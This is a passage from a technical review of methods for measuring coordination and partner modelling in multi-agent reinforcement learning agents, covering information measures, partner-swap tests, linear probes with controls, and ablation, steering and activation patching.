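| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

MPE was the only benchmark in which every scenario met all the criteria. Even there, small changes to what each agent can see led to different behaviour. In Simple Reference, each of two agents sees the other's goal and has a wide message channel, so goal information is available at every step. Memory contributed little to the agents' actions (normalised HAR of about 0.06). In Speaker–Listener, only a stationary speaker sees the goal, and it has to use a narrow message channel to guide a moving listener. Directed information was highest in this task, at above 0.15. In Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks without messages, HAR and PIF were the highest of the three scenarios.

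The two versions of Overcooked are a more direct test of the measures. In V1, both cooks see everything, and PIF was present in one of five layouts. V2 hides information from teammates, and PIF was present in nine of eleven. Only six of the V2 layouts are new, so at least three of those nine also appear in V1, and new layouts can't explain the whole difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers trained V1 agents with IPPO only and V2 agents with both algorithms, which gave V2 twice as many chances to produce a positive result.

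That problem affects the whole table. If the estimates scattered evenly around the shuffled mean, at least one of four independent set-ups would exceed it 15 times out of 16. The actual rate must be lower, since many measures came out absent, but the findings of absence are still better supported than the findings of presence.

The lack of a gain from memory also depends on the particular agents. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, yet recurrent policies had no significant advantage. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of recurrent networks in that game. A better algorithm might benefit from memory, but explaining existing agents requires knowing what those agents do.

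Finally, the measures detect statistical dependence but can't establish its cause. One of the study's decision rules describes positive DAI as "genuine causal influence", but the discussion of the results rightly withdraws this claim. Suppose A sees a light one step before B does, and both then use it to choose a door. A's past predicts B's door and B's own past doesn't, so DAI is 1 bit even though nothing has passed from A to B.

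### The measures at the two doors

We can see what each measure can detect by calculating it exactly for the four pairs in the two-door game. The table gives the values in bits at the step when B chooses, with A as the other agent. It also includes a simpler measure from the same study, observation–action relevance (OAR), which is I(o_{i,t}; a_{i,t}).

| Pair | OAR | HAR | PIF | AA | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
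| Fixed roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembered light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Watching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four pairs coordinate perfectly, yet AA is positive only for the remembered light and DAI only for watching.

With fixed roles, B always goes right, so there is no uncertainty about its door to reduce. AA is therefore 0 in the clearest case of distinct roles, although Tessera and colleagues suggest that positive AA may indicate agents taking such roles. (The normalised measures are undefined here because they divide zero by zero.)

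With the visible light, B's door varies, but B's current observation fully determines it. Once we know where the light points, A's door gives no further information about B's, so AA is 0. DAI is also 0, because either the light comes on only when the agents choose, and neither agent's past contains it, or it was on earlier, and B's own past already contains it.

When the agents have to remember the light, their current observations are blank. Given only those observations, B is equally likely to choose either door, but knowing A's door reveals B's because both agents remember the same flash. AA is therefore 1 bit. DAI is 0 because B's own past includes the flash, so A's past adds no information about B's choice.

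In the watching pair, A moves before B chooses. A's past includes the door it took, but B sees that door only in its current observation, which DAI leaves out, so DAI is 1 bit. If B waited one step after seeing A's door, the observation would be in B's own past and DAI would fall to 0, although B's strategy would be the same.

PIF is 0 for every pair in the example, and exact PIF is 0 for any decentralised team. Each agent chooses independently, using only its own history and current observation, so once everything agent j has observed is known, information about agent i can't improve a prediction of j's action. The positive results in 26 scenarios must therefore come from the estimation. A hidden state has 64 or 128 numbers, too many for estimators that compare nearby data points to account for fully, so they probably attribute to agent i some information that j already had. The shuffled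 baseline doesn't correct for this, because shuffling also separates j's actions from j's own history. Estimated PIF may still respond to real differences between tasks, as the Overcooked comparison suggests, but it isn't good evidence that one agent uses another's private information.

AA detects information that both agents remember, and DAI detects information from one agent's past that has only just reached the other. Neither measure detects everything that makes the agents' actions fit together, so the experimenter has to intervene to detect the rest.

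### Partners from other training runs

Replacing the partner with one that always goes left or always goes right quickly reveals fixed roles. A researcher with several trained teams can also test conventions by swapping partners between teams, which requires no scripted agents.

Suppose ten pairs with fixed roles learn separately, and A goes left in five of them and right in the other five. The original pairs never collide, but when each A is combined with each B from a different run, 50 of the 90 new pairs go to the same door. Watching pairs don't collide in any of the 90 combinations, provided A moves first in every run. Light followers might also collide, since A may learn to take the door the light points to in some runs and B may learn to take it in others. In that case, changing the light distinguishes them from the pairs with fixed roles.

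The training runs must otherwise be alike. Atif and Atif measured how much longer a predator took to capture prey with a partner from another run, but each run also had its own arrangement of obstacles. The new partner was unfamiliar with both the map and its teammate, and either kind of unfamiliarity could have slowed the hunt. Training every team on the same maps avoids this problem.

Their main test asks whether a pair achieves more than its members' separate contributions. They call this "the pair beats its parts". If C(x, y) is the capture rate of predators x and y, and r is a predator that moves at random, the test amounts to

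gain = C(1, 2) − C(1, r) − C(r, 2) + C(r, r)

If two random predators make 2 captures per hundred steps, and pairing either trained predator with a random one raises the pair's total to 5, then each trained predator adds 3. Two trained predators that hunt independently should therefore make 8, which counts as zero gain. More than 8 captures is evidence that they hunt better together.

Atif and Atif wrote down their predictions and pass criteria before measuring coordination. To pass, an effect had to go the same way in at least 8 of 10 runs, be statistically significant and reach a minimum size. On the smaller of their two grids, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators did in 20 of 24 combinations of learning methods and settings. But they took positions on opposite sides of the prey less often than random predators in 21 combinations, and the pair outperformed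 its individual members in only 2. Those 2 results disappeared when the agents stopped making the occasional random moves they had made in training. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would often arrive together, so arriving together is poor evidence of teamwork. The task didn't require teamwork, since one predator could capture prey alone.

The test detects agents that are suited to each other in particular, but it can miss an agent that adapts to any partner. In the two-door game, using success rates instead of capture rates, the gain for the pair with fixed roles is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For the watching pair it is 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, because B avoids a random partner as well as it avoids A, provided that partner moves first. An experimenter should therefore look at C(1, r) and C(r, 2) separately as well as at the gain.

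### Hiding what an agent sees

Substituting the partner changes everything the partner does. To find out which part of the partner's behaviour matters, the experimenter can keep the same partner and change what the agent observes. Hiding A's position from the B that watches A should raise B's collision rate to 50%, while hiding it from an agent that follows the light should make no difference.

Hiding information from an agent by replacing it with zeros can be misleading. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that a network may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the part that changed contained no useful information. Reward may then drop only because the network has never seen such an observation. Substituting a value from another round is safer. If B observes A at the left door when A has actually gone right, and B chooses its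 door by watching A, B will go right and collide. A network that had merely broken down would be unlikely to make this specific mistake every time. For a recurrent agent, the substitution has to start early enough to keep the true information out of its memory.

Lowe and colleagues also distinguished positive signalling from positive listening, a distinction that applies to any possible signal between agents. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Their experiments showed that agents can signal even when no other agent listens.

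Pairs of agents played games in which a table gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The rewards were random and changed each round. Both agents saw the table and could send a message before acting. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated what it was about to do. But when the researchers changed the messages, the other agent's behaviour stayed practically the same in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

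They then repeated the training but delivered a random message in place of each real one, so the messages could not have been useful. In the smallest games, the score for dependence between an agent's message and its next action was 0.198, against 0.202 with normal messages. The score fell to 0.028 when the agents used separate networks for messages and actions. Before that, they had used the same hidden layers for both, and training had organised those layers according to the action the agent was about to take, so the messages picked up this information by accident. The receiver did not need the messages, since the researchers could predict the sender's action about as well from the reward table alone.

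The same test is needed for movements. To find out whether B responds to A's half-step towards its door, an experimenter can take a round in which A goes right, show B a half-step to the left from another round, and see which door B takes.

Later papers have both tightened and loosened the definition of listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after actively processing it. That definition may suit the study of language, but it is less useful for explaining coordination because it blurs the difference between holding information and using it.

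### Looking for situations where coordination fails

Well-trained teams rarely fail, so an experimenter may need to search for failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method for agents trained by Q-learning, in which each network estimates the total future reward Q that would follow each available action. Teammates share a reward, so their estimates for their best actions should roughly agree. The method adds up the disagreements between every pair of agents in a state s:

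D(s) = Σ_{i<j} | max Q_i − max Q_j |

The filter calculates D for a possible starting position and runs the episode only if D exceeds a threshold, normally set so that about one start in ten qualifies. In Speaker–Listener with separate networks, this filter combined with an evolutionary search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, or 23%. A failure was defined as an episode whose reward fell in roughly the worst 5% of random episodes, so random starts had a failure rate of 5%.

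The method made no difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because between 63% and 85% of failures there had no large disagreement at any step. Sharing weights between agents also weakened the signal. When agents in Simple Spread had separate networks, D exceeded the threshold at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of the others. When they shared a network, the figures were 26% and 25%. Two copies of the same network can disagree only when they receive different observations. The method also needs estimates of the value of each action, which agents trained with PPO don't provide.

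Agreement doesn't guarantee success either. If two agents from different training runs both always go left, each predicts it will earn 1, because it always earned 1 with the partner it trained with. D is zero, but they collide in every round. Searching for disagreements therefore can't replace swapping partners.

Low reward also doesn't identify a coordination failure, since one agent may have played badly. In Simple Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed episodes and in 22% of the rest, so about half the failures involved no collision. Researchers have to inspect and test each failure, for example by replaying the same start with one agent replaced. The confirmed coordination failures are useful for studying the networks, because explanations that agree about ordinary play can make different predictions there. For example, B might collide with a partner that turns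 back at the last moment. We would expect that collision if B stores the partner's first approach, but not if B reacts to the partner's current position.

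## Probing hidden states for information about a partner

The usual way to test whether B stores its partner's first approach is to train a probe on B's activations. Probes take little compute and often succeed, so most of the effort goes into interpreting the successful results.

### From a property to a score

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds of the two-door game with one partner, and both move at the same time. The partner always goes left, always goes right, or alternates, starting at either door with equal probability. The agent is not told which of the three types its partner is. A researcher wants to know whether the agent's hidden state encodes the partner's type.

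The researcher first defines the property precisely enough for the simulator to label it. "The partner's intention" is too vague, but "the partner's type" and "the landmark the partner occupies at the last step" are precise enough. The researcher then runs several thousand episodes without further training and saves the observation, activations, action and label at every step.

The researcher then splits the episodes into a training set to train the probe and a test set to score it. Each episode must go entirely into one set. Hidden states one step apart are often nearly identical, so if step 11 is in the training set and step 12 is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes the same precaution with language models, keeping all the states from one chain of reasoning in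 the same set. The test set should also contain partners that are missing from the training set, because a probe may recognise a familiar partner by some quirk.

A linear probe gives each possible label k the probability

p(y = k | h_t) = exp(w_k · h_t + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t + b_j)

Here w_k is a list of weights, one for each unit in the hidden state h_t, and b_k is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results for each label, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. Training leaves the policy fixed and adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels more probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

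The main reason to keep the probe linear is that a flexible probe, like a flexible alignment map, can itself compute the property. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of a network trained on poker, adds a theoretical reason. The probabilities of the next observation are a linear function of a player's beliefs, so a network trained to predict observations should represent these beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a policy trained on reward, which isn't trained to predict observations.

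Training a separate probe for each time step gives a curve of accuracy over time, and in this game we can calculate the best possible curve. Before the first round, the best possible accuracy is 33%. If the partner then goes left, it is twice as likely to be the type that always goes left as the type that alternates, so the best guess is right two times in three. After the second round, the type is certain. A probe that scores 60% before the first round is using leaked information, such as a starting position that differs between types. A probe stuck at 67% after ten rounds suggests that the hidden state keeps only the partner's last move. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a sensible curve for two agents choosing corridors, rising from chance at the first step to a class-averaged score of 0.903 by step five, although the agents shared weights.

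The score should also allow for uneven labels. If 90% of partners always go left, a probe that answers "always left" every time is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class:

balanced accuracy = (1/K) Σ_k (correct answers in class k / cases in class k)

The same useless probe gets 100% on one type and 0% on the other two, so its balanced accuracy is 33%. For properties with two values, researchers often report the area under the ROC curve instead. This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.

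### Five controls

A score means little without something to compare it with, and each of these comparisons rules out a different explanation.

| Control | How to run it | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Give the most common label every time | Uneven labels |
| Shuffled labels | Swap labels between whole episodes and train again | Leaks between the training and test sets |
| Raw observation | Train the same probe on the network's input | A property that was already easy to read |
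| Untrained network | Train the same probe on a network with random weights | Random mixing of the input |
| Own goal | Predict the partner's goal from the agent's own | An agent that represents only its own plan |

The labels need to be shuffled as whole episodes, because shuffling individual steps would also destroy the continuity that can inflate a probe's score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels this way, using ten different shuffles, for networks that track properties of a sequence. When the property was whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, control probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

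*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced another kind of shuffle in research on language. It gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by learning the words individually. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to such a task is to memorise the labels and guess for any word that did not appear in training. This reliance on memorisation makes the control more useful for studying partners. If the researcher gives every partner a random type and keeps it for all that partner's episodes, a probe that still does well is recognising individuals, and its score should fall to chance on new partners.

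An untrained network can be a hard control to beat. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each observation into its hidden state, so traces of what the partner did can persist for a while without any learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on randomly labelled words dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. The score on a random-label control therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, which is a reason to run both the random-label and untrained-network controls.

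A feed-forward layer cannot contain more information than the raw observation it is computed from, so if a probe does better on the layer than on the observation, the property has only become easier to read. For a recurrent network, the fair comparison is with a stretch of past observations.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) used five consecutive observations as the control. Its players, in teams of two, each have an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Probes predicted whether the teammate was closest to the ball with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 from the observations and 0.84 from the LSTM state. They predicted whether the teammate was lying on the ground less accurately from the LSTM state (0.79) than from the observations (0.87), which would not have been apparent without the control. The paper suggests that whether the teammate is on the ground may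 matter less to the player's behaviour.

The football study split its data by time step, though. It sampled 500,000 steps from 512 games, nearly 1,000 per game, so almost every test state had close neighbours from the same game in the training set. This could inflate all the scores, perhaps most of all for the LSTM state, because it retains more information about the particular game.

Researchers can also favour the network by giving it more chances than the control. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a single-agent study, sets a good example by reporting the raw-input score beside each network score and flagging the cases where the raw input scores higher. However, the network's score is the best from seven sets of activations, while the raw input gets one attempt. With enough attempts, some set of activations will beat the control by chance.

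### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of this kind. Three agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks. They share a reward that is higher when each landmark has an agent close by and lower when agents collide. Each agent observes 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The policies are feed-forward networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The training algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that takes all the agents' observations and actions as input.

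After 100,000 episodes of training, the researchers recorded another 4,000 and kept a quarter of them for testing. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 25 steps in an episode to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, against 33% for chance. Their accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose as the episode went on. Probes on the observation and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the agent's actions were right about 33% of the time.

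Those results come from a modified version of the training, because in the ordinary version each agent had a favourite landmark, which was a serious confound. In the table, the first figure in each cell is how often the agent covered that landmark in the 48% of episodes in which the team covered all three. The second figure is the percentage of episodes in which the team covered all three when the agent was tested with two replacement partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one free.

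| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

In the counted episodes, always answering "landmark 3" would predict agent 3's landmark with 99% accuracy. A probe could learn the same answer through its constant b_k and ignore the activations. The tests with fixed partners show that the preferences also governed behaviour. When landmark 2 was the only free one, agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 2% of episodes. The figures are from one training run, but the other runs had a similar pattern.

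In ordinary training, each agent finds the same teammate at the same place in its list of observations, so it can learn that teammate's habits. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each training episode. Agents trained this way covered all the landmarks about as often with fixed partners as with each other. Two alternatives were less successful. Training several versions of each agent improved results with familiar partners, but results with fixed partners still lagged behind. Sharing one network among all three agents improved results with fixed partners but worsened them with familiar ones.

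Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model one another's intentions. But their policies have no memory and do not observe the other agents' velocities, so whatever the first hidden layer contains about a partner's goal must come from a single snapshot of everyone's positions. A partner standing beside landmark 2 will probably finish there, and representing that is much simpler than inferring an intention.

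The probe scored higher on the hidden layer than on the observation, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Finding the landmark closest to a partner requires comparing distances, which a linear probe can't calculate from coordinates. A layer of 128 units that turn negative sums into zeros may make the comparison easier to read even if its weights are random. The study compared its probes with observations, actions and random noise, but not with an untrained network, which would have controlled for this.

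### What an agent's own goal reveals

Shuffling also doesn't rule out that the probe succeeds by using the agent's own goal. Suppose the three agents always finish at three different landmarks and have no preference among them. If agent 1's activations represent only that it is heading for landmark 1, a probe can rule out that landmark for agent 2 and guess between the other two. It will be right 50% of the time, even though agent 1 has no information about agent 2.

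This figure assumes that the probe can read the agent's own target perfectly. Suppose it reads the target correctly with probability q, and its errors are evenly spread. When it misreads the target, its guess about the other agent falls half the time on the landmark where agent 1 is really going, which is always wrong. The other half of its guesses fall on the third landmark and are right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

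q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/4 = (1 + q) / 4

This is 50% when q is 1, 45% when q is 0.8, and 33% when the probe can only guess the agent's own target at random. Matiisen and colleagues found that each agent's own landmark was generally easier to predict than the other agents' landmarks, so q was well above chance.

The agents did not always cover all the landmarks, which weakens the effect. With ordinary training, they did so in 48% of episodes. If their final landmarks were unrelated in the other 52%, perfect knowledge of one's own target would give an accuracy of 0.48 × 50% + 0.52 × 33% = 41%. This figure is only an illustration, because the shuffled agents had their own coverage rate. It may also be too low, because a team can fail when one agent is late even if all three were heading for different landmarks.

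The agent's own goal could therefore account for most of the advantage over chance at the bottom of the 50–70% range, but reaching 70% requires some information about the other agents. The likely source is their visible positions, especially since accuracy rose as those agents approached their landmarks.

A researcher can separate these explanations by scoring the probe only on episodes in which agent 1 finishes at landmark 1. Agent 1's own goal then doesn't help predict whether agent 2 will finish at landmark 2 or 3. The researcher should also compare the probe with a baseline that predicts agent 2 will finish at whichever landmark it is closest to. Only a score above both chance and this baseline would suggest that agent 1 represents more than its own plan and its partner's position.

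The problem is worst with two agents. When n agents cover n targets, an agent's own target predicts any other agent's target with accuracy 1/(n − 1), which is 100% when n is 2. In the two-door game, a successful pair always takes different doors, so the agent goes left in exactly the rounds where its partner goes right. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that, in general, when two variables are linear functions of each other, no linear probe can tell which one a network represents. The researcher has to break this correlation, for example by recording rounds with a replacement partner that sometimes chooses the same door as the agent.

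A high probe score for an agent's own goal doesn't show that the agent ignores its partner. The watching agent goes right because its partner went left, so its plan contains information from its partner.

### Partners of different speeds

The most thorough study of partner models in recurrent agents is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025). Its agent cooks in Overcooked with partners that differ in skill at two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner has a cooldown for each subtask, which is the number of steps it must wait between actions. A partner might be fast at preparing and slow at serving. The agent can't see the cooldowns, but it has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on, so it benefits from learning what its partner is good at.

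The agent is a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, trained by PPO on reward alone. Training partners have cooldowns drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and evaluation partners from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The agent's own cooldown is 2. When the researchers made the agent faster, it tended to learn a policy that didn't depend on the partner, presumably because it could do most of the task itself.

Across five kitchens, the agent delivered more soup with new partners than either a feed-forward agent or a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner did. It was also better at assigning partners to the subtask they were faster at. This behaviour is a good reason to look inside the network.

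The researchers recorded 46 partners in each kitchen, with 20 random starts per partner. They averaged the hidden states from the start of the episode up to step t, then trained a linear probe on the average to predict the partner's speed at one subtask. They compared the full version of the agent, a version trained with a single partner, and a "non-influential" version that trained with varied partners but couldn't choose their subtask. In the paper's accuracy curves, all three start level with a baseline probe and rise as the agent gains experience of its partner. The full version rises the most and the non-influential one the least.

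The ranking supports the claim in the paper's title that agents learn about partners when the knowledge is useful. But the single-partner agent had never needed to tell partners apart, and its hidden states still revealed partners' speeds better than the non-influential agent's did. Some of this information must therefore come from ordinary play, without any training pressure to model partners.

Averaging could explain much of this. If one hidden unit is 1 when the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise, its average over a long episode is 0.25 for a partner that acts every fourth step and 0.1 for one that acts every tenth. The averaging counts the partner's actions, so a probe on the averages can easily separate the two partners even though the agent never holds an estimate of speed. A probe on h_t alone would test what the agent remembers, and a probe on averaged raw observations would show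 how much the averaging contributes.

The baseline is a probe trained on random numbers with the real labels, so it can learn only how common each speed is. Comparing the other probes with it shows that they aren't merely exploiting uneven labels. But any input that varies with the partner should beat this baseline, including the raw observations and the hidden state of an untrained network, so the comparison can't show that training taught the agent to represent its partner.

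The researchers put 16 of each partner's 20 starts in the training set and the other 4 in the test set, so the probe had been trained on every partner in the test set. A linear probe in 128 dimensions can generally fit any labels to 46 distinct clusters. If each partner has its own cluster, the probe can learn 46 separate answers even if no direction in the hidden state represents speed. The result would still mean that the network distinguishes partners, which differ only in their speeds. Testing on new combinations of speeds would show whether it encodes speed in a general way.

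The three agents also had different experiences during recording. The full agent could try its partner at both subtasks at any time. The non-influential agent had to wait for its partner's subtask to change, which, according to the appendix, happened halfway through. Until then it had no evidence about the second speed, so its hidden state would contain less information about the partner even if it remembered everything it saw. Feeding the same recorded observations to all three networks would remove this difference, though some of those observations would be unfamiliar to some of the networks.

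### Switching partners and cooking blind

Mon-Williams and colleagues also changed the partner in the middle of an episode. In training, the partner changed at a random point in half the episodes. In the test, the agent began with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and at step 300 of 600 the partner became slow at preparing and fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned its partner to preparing ingredients before the switch and to serving after it.

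The researchers also compared the hidden states with those from episodes where the partner never changed, using UMAP to project them onto a two-dimensional map. Before the switch, the states lay roughly where they did with constant partners of the first kind, and afterwards they moved to match those with constant partners of the second kind. The kitchen stayed the same, so this shift is much better evidence than the probe curves that the agent's internal state depends on its partner. But the agent also issued different assignments after the switch, so the shift could reflect its own plan rather than knowledge of the partner.

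The last experiment used blind agents, which could observe only their own location, orientation and what they were holding. The partner prepared ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random, which ranged from never to always. With six new partners in each kitchen, blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and feed-forward agents averaged 1.08.

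The paper reports only behavioural results for these agents, but concludes that they developed internal representations of their partners. An agent could perhaps do well by trying to collect soup and fetching ingredients itself whenever it failed to get any. That rule needs some memory and adjusts to the partner's skill, but contains no estimate of that skill.

The main experiments and the appendix include no causal test of the hidden state. The researchers propose one for future work, in which an agent would start with the final hidden state from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the 20 random starts show how consistent one network is but give little evidence of how often training produces such a network.

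### Card games, Hanabi and other tasks

Probing studies of other multi-agent games vary in how much they reveal about partners. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) tested whether the internal states of agents playing Capture the Flag encoded 200 yes-or-no facts about the game. One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. This unit clearly represents something about a teammate, but only about the present state of the game. Like most of the football features, it doesn't show whether the agent represents what its teammate intends or is able to do.

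Hidden cards are a stricter test, because a player has to infer them. *SkyNet* (2026) trained linear probes on 44,179 decisions from 150 card games and scored them with R², the fraction of the variation in a quantity that the probe explains. For the total of the opponents' hidden cards, the ordinary agent's R² was not positive, meaning that the probe did no better than always predicting the average. A version whose training also rewarded predicting hidden information, conditioned on which player was asking, reached 0.168, which is still a small effect.

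In Hanabi, where players give each other hints, recent work has mostly looked for beliefs and conventions outside the policy. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains a separate network to estimate the hidden cards. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions from play by calculating the exact probability that a card is safe to play, given the hints and the visible cards, and counting how much more often players succeed than this predicts. Blocking a convention in one situation reduced performance only slightly, because the meaning moved to other situations. Blocking it in several situations at once reduced performance by far more than the sum of the separate reductions.

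Their calculation could also be a control for a probe. If a probe on a player's hidden state predicts safe cards better than the exact probability does, the hidden state must contain information that isn't in the literal hints, such as the meaning of a convention.

Some studies measure predictions that the agent is designed to make. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has an Overcooked agent predict the next state of the kitchen and reads the partner's expected movement from that prediction. As with the teammate predictions in TeamReg, the agent may or may not use these predictions to choose its actions. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) train an encoder to extract information about other agents from the controlled agent's observations, and they give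 the encoder's output directly to the agent's policy. Returns were significantly higher than without the encoder. A successful probe of such an encoder would mainly confirm that its training worked.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) goes further and uses a separate observer network that watches other agents' past episodes and learns to predict what they will do. We can't tell from its accuracy what the agents themselves know about each other. However, an observer that receives only what one agent saw would give a useful estimate of how much that agent could have known about its partner. We could calculate this by hand for the three types of partner at the two doors, but in most games nobody can.

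### What success and failure leave undecided

A probe that beats all five controls shows that the activations contain readable information about the partner. It doesn't rule out a shared cause, such as the light in the two-door game, or show whether the policy uses the information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes language models for facts such as an opponent's strategy or private cards, and describes a gap between what the models' activations contain and how the models act.

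A failed probe is even less conclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026), in a review of the method, calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence" because it shows only that the information was not linearly readable where the researcher looked. Matiisen and colleagues would have found less if they had examined only the second hidden layer. *SkyNet* describes its ordinary agent as discarding hidden information entirely, but its probes showed only that they could not read that information.

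Poor coordination doesn't show that a policy lacks information about its partner either. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found that transformers, a type of network that takes in a whole history at once, failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked V2. It attributes this to an inability to infer the partners' policies. A transformer that inferred those policies but failed to act on them would perform just as badly, and probes could help distinguish between these two explanations.

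An agent can even represent everything it needs to predict its partner's next choice in a form that a linear probe misses. Suppose half the partners alternate between two doors and half repeat their last choice. One unit in the agent records the last door and another records whether the partner alternates. Together, the two units determine the next door. After choosing left, a partner that repeats chooses left again, while one that alternates chooses right. But each door is equally likely given either unit alone, and when all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe trained on the two units predicts the next door with only 50% accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer would reach 100%, but the researcher would then have to find out whether the policy combines the two units or only the probe does.

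## Testing whether the policy uses what a probe finds

To find out whether the policy uses information that a probe can read, a researcher has to change that information inside the network and see whether the agent acts differently. The three usual methods are ablation, which removes the information; steering, which pushes it towards a chosen value; and activation patching, which replaces it with a value from another run.

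In a variation on the two-door game, agent A watches agent B walk towards one of the doors. A screen then hides B from A for five steps before both agents go through a door. A has learned to take the opposite door from B, and a probe can decode which way B was heading from A's hidden state.

### Removing, adding and replacing information

For ablation, the researcher takes the difference between the probe's weights for "right" and its weights for "left", and scales it to length 1. This gives a direction v, and the product v · h measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. If m is the average of this product over many rounds, the intervention is

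h′ = h − (v · h − m) v

The hidden state now has the same value along v wherever B went, and its components at right angles to v are unchanged. The average is a safer choice than zero because zero may never occur in play. If A relies on this direction alone, it should collide in half the rounds but still walk normally to a door. The researcher has to repeat the ablation at every step until A chooses, since other units may otherwise restore the information.

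For steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

A good unit for the strength α is the gap between the average values of v · h in the two cases. If v · h averages 1.5 when B went right and −0.5 when B went left, the gap is 2. Adding 2v to a typical "left" state gives it the reading of a typical "right" state, and A should then go left. Testing only one strength can mislead in either direction, so it is better to try a range, such as a quarter, a half, one, two and four gaps, and to subtract the same amounts from "right" states. An effect that appears only at ten gaps shows how the network behaves in states it never reaches by itself.

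Checking the result with the same probe does not show whether the policy uses the direction, because adding αv raises v · h by α whatever the network does with it. Evidence has to come from the agent's behaviour or from activations that the researcher did not edit.

Activation patching uses a source run and a base run, as in an interchange intervention. In the source run B goes right, and the researcher saves A's hidden state just after B disappears. In the base run everything starts the same way except that B goes left. At the same step, the researcher overwrites A's hidden state with the saved one and lets the round continue. If A uses its memory of B, it should now go left and collide. It is also possible to replace only the part along v, using a formula given by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*:

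h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

| Choice | Ablation | Steering | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | The probe's direction, then larger parts of the hidden state | The probe's direction, or the average difference between the two cases | The whole hidden state, then smaller parts |
| When | Every step until the agent chooses | One step, then every step | The same step in both runs, after the partner has revealed its goal |
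| How strongly | Set to the average | A range around the natural gap | As in the source run |
| Control | Random directions, with changes of equal size | Random vectors of equal length | A source run in which the partner had the same goal |

The random vectors are necessary because almost any change to the hidden state can disturb a network. The researcher should use dozens and report how many had as large an effect as the probe's direction. Even dozens are a fairly weak control, because in a hidden state of 128 numbers, a random vector has on average only 1/128 of its squared length along any one direction that the policy uses. A stronger control is the difference between two hidden states from rounds in which B went the same way, rescaled to the same length, because it lies along directions in which the activations vary.

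*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. It describes evidence as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### The next action and the whole episode

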